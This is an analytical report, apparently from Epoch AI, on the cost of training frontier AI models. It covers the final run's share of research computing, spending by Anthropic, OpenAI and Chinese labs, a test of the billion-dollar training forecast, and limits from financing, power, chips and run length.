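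In all four rows of the table, higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute. Computing per dollar improves by about 1.4× a year, which cuts the cost of a given run to about a sixth after five years. But developers have increased the size of their runs much faster than that, so their bills have kept rising. If computing per dollar stopped improving, developers who still wanted 5× as much compute every year would have to increase their spending 5× a year instead of 3.5×. Compute would grow only about 1.4× a year if budgets stopped growing instead.

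## Costs beyond the final training run, and the billion-dollar forecast

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. The cost of a final run therefore understates what a company has to spend to produce a frontier model.

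### The final run's share of research computing

Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs by applying the rental formula to the training compute of each company's published models. Companies pay for much of a model's research months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months that began one quarter later.

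| Company | Spending period | Research computing | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For every dollar they spent on final runs, the three companies spent between $3.40 and $9.40 on other research computing.

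The shares are rough estimates. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different rents, utilisation rates and, for some models, amounts of compute. The most uncertain training cost was that of MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, but that figure is too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing services from other companies but not its own hardware.

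Final training runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments use GPUs less efficiently. The chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or restart failed jobs.

A company behind the frontier should be able to skip some experiments by copying what worked for the leaders, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with the Claude models to use as training data. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds in general.

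### Staff and the purchase of hardware

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. To allow for experiments and failed attempts, they multiplied the computing used in the final run by 1.2 to 4, then added the pay of researchers and engineers. Staff made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. If company stock is not counted as pay, the staff share falls to between a fifth and a third.

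The staff estimates start from the list of contributors that developers publish with a model. For GPT-4, which had 284 contributors, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model and cost $330,000 a year:

284 × 0.20 × $330,000 ≈ $19 million a year

The 20% figure is a guess from a range of 5% to 80%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, partly because it has 941 listed contributors and partly because Google gets its TPUs cheaply, which lowers the hardware cost.

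Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost about $90 million, compared with $40 million for the final run including energy. If hardware made up 47–64% of the project's cost, the total was $140–190 million. That may be too low, because Cottier and colleagues assumed that development takes at most about four times the computing of the final run, while OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final runs. OpenAI's budget also covered research not tied to any particular model, so the two ratios are not fully comparable.

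Developers also need to finance the hardware before training starts. If the purchase cost kept growing 2.5× a year from the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware, it would reach about $26 billion by the start of 2027. That is more than two-thirds of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a complete one-gigawatt data centre.

### What whole companies spend

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarter's spending also exceeded the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing grows 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

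Part of Anthropic's increase came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, in which Anthropic attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in charges for a donation programme. Anthropic says the short-term computing costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. It made up about half of the quarter's computing bill.

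These totals include the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI separates that from research for three companies:

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
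| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, so they are less reliable.

### Testing the billion-dollar forecast

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They began with GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and extended the growth rate of 2.4× a year over the next 3.8 years:

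$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The trend line crosses $1 billion in November 2026. Using the ends of the 90% interval for the growth rate, 2.0× and 2.9×, gives projected costs of $560 million and $2.3 billion. GPT-4's cost is also uncertain, and starting from the ends of its range, $12 million and $160 million, gives $330 million and $4.5 billion.

The most expensive known training run cost well under $1 billion. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The amortised method gives a similar result. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 400 million GPU-hours on H100s at 35% utilisation, which would cost about $500 million on chips that had been available for two years. The cost would be higher if reinforcement learning lowered the utilisation.

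Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which puts it at about $400 million in 2023 dollars. Grok 4 may still hold the record, since its estimated cost is close to that figure.

Grok 4 cost more to train than the forecast of about $300 million for July 2025, when it was released. A year later, the forecast had risen to about $740 million, but the highest known training cost had barely increased, if at all. Based on public data, the forecast is therefore on course to be too high by a factor of more than two.

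But the public data probably miss the most expensive runs. Epoch AI's database includes only publicly announced models. Outsiders can estimate training compute for only some of them, and fewer still have a cost estimate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish the details needed for these estimates, while Epoch AI knows a lot about xAI's data centres, which may help explain why an xAI model leads the list. The highest known cost is therefore a minimum for the true record, and it could rise as researchers add estimates for models already released.

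Company budgets are large enough for a billion-dollar run. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 goes to research, and final runs take 9.6% of research spending as they did in 2024, they will cost about $2.4 billion in total, divided among all the models OpenAI releases. But the forecast uses amortised costs, which average about half of rental costs. The $2.4 billion is at rental prices, so the amortised total is about $1.2 billion, and a single run would have to use most of that to reach $1 billion.

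Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise sooner. In an April 2024 interview cited by Cottier and colleagues, he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years. The first prediction looks too high for OpenAI, whose final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million in total, though Amodei may have been including costs beyond the final run. No public evidence supports a $10 billion run by late 2026. Such a run would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing budget for the year, or about half of what Anthropic spent on computing for all purposes in the first nine months.

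### What could slow the growth in costs

Investors have been willing to lend based on AI companies' expected future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. The company's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion at the time, yet lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion.

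Most of that money, $34.5 billion, goes to a company set up for the deal. It borrows from investors, buys Google TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover some of their money from the hardware, and Broadcom covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion doesn't have Broadcom's protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The rate is higher partly because the unprotected lenders are repaid last.

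Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would raise another $56–63 billion before fees.

Financing is therefore unlikely to stop a billion-dollar run, but it could limit growth later. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is 13 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Much of its borrowing depends on guarantees from Google and Broadcom. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Google's parent company and four other large technology companies would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter.

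At recent growth rates, one company's research computing would also soon cost more than the whole industry now invests in AI. If the cost of the largest run rose 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $260 billion in five years. If final runs still made up a tenth of research computing, the company would need $2.6 trillion for research alone. The world's capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

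A billion-dollar training run does not need an unusual amount of power by current standards. At $2.02 per chip per hour, $1 billion pays for about 495 million hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Finishing in 100 days would take about 206,000 chips, which would need roughly 0.43 gigawatts at 480,000 chips per gigawatt. The five data centres that investors have financed for Anthropic will together supply 1.43 gigawatts, although they are at separate sites and not yet complete.

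A $10 billion run would need 4.3 gigawatts for 100 days, or 1.6 gigawatts for nine months. Runs of that size could be harder to power because sites with a large grid connection and permits are scarce. Anthropic's supplier, Fluidstack, worked with several developers to secure sites in parallel. These five sites show that one well-funded company can find power, but they are weak evidence about how much remains for others.

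The chips for a billion-dollar run already exist. The run's 206,000 GB200s equal about 515,000 H100s in computing power, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the largest training runs, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, half the 5× growth rate of training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their total computing power also grew 5× a year, their share would double every year, and they would need the entire supply within about two years. A single run could keep growing for longer by using a larger share of its developer's chips.

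Demand from users competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can process grows 3–4× a year, while demand for tokens grows about 10×. Anthropic's use of expensive short-term computing is another sign of a shortage. But a shortage limits computing more directly than it limits spending. If the price of a GPU-hour rises, a training run can cost more even when it uses no more compute.

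**Run length.** Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. A longer run gets more computing time but has to start earlier, with older chips and less efficient algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms improve efficiency 3× a year and better hardware 1.35×. The combined growth rate, g, is then ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year. For a fixed finishing date, the result of a run that lasts L years is proportional to

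L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g, which is about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved only 2× a year, the best length would be about 12 months.

Training times for leading language models have grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This is the earliest estimated date for any of the limits, but developers can get around it by using more chips at once, which raises the up-front cost but hardly changes the amortised cost of a run. If they do not add chips, growth in the cost of a run could slow from 3.5× to about 2.5× a year.

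### Cheaper training for a fixed capability

At Epoch AI's rates of improvement for algorithms (3× a year) and hardware (1.35× a year), the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million a year later and $6 million after two years. Frontier training costs still rise because developers spend the savings, and more money, on training more capable models.

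The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, finds that it fell by around 5× to 10× a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that it has fallen by 13× a year since 2023 across five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. Both estimates are for the price of using AI, not the cost of training it, and Thompson attributes the fall partly to market forces, as well as to better hardware and algorithms.

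The best-known example of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report gives a cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That many GPU-hours is plausible. Training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the H800s would have averaged roughly a third of their peak FP16 speed.

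The $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff and buying the hardware. If the final run made up 9.6–22.6% of research computing, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the full computing cost would be $25–58 million. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips. A cluster of that many H100s would cost about $124 million, at an estimated $60,500 for each chip and its share of the server and network.

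Even the $5.6 million was close to the existing trend. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million on the amortised measure, or perhaps $80 million at rental prices. If the rental cost of matching GPT-4 fell fourfold a year, it would have been about $6.5 million by the time DeepSeek-V3 came out. DeepSeek-V3 was probably better than the original GPT-4, so it was somewhat ahead of the trend, but its low cost did not show that frontier training had become cheap.

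DeepSeek's next well-known model, DeepSeek-R1, came after OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch AI adds that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

Companies that follow the leading AI developers can spend less because they can copy published methods or train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice often called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

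Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed to match a leading model's broad abilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The follower's costs also exclude what the leader spent on the original model. A company that wanted to overtake the leaders would have to pay for more of its own experiments, and the leaders could make distillation harder by keeping their best models private.
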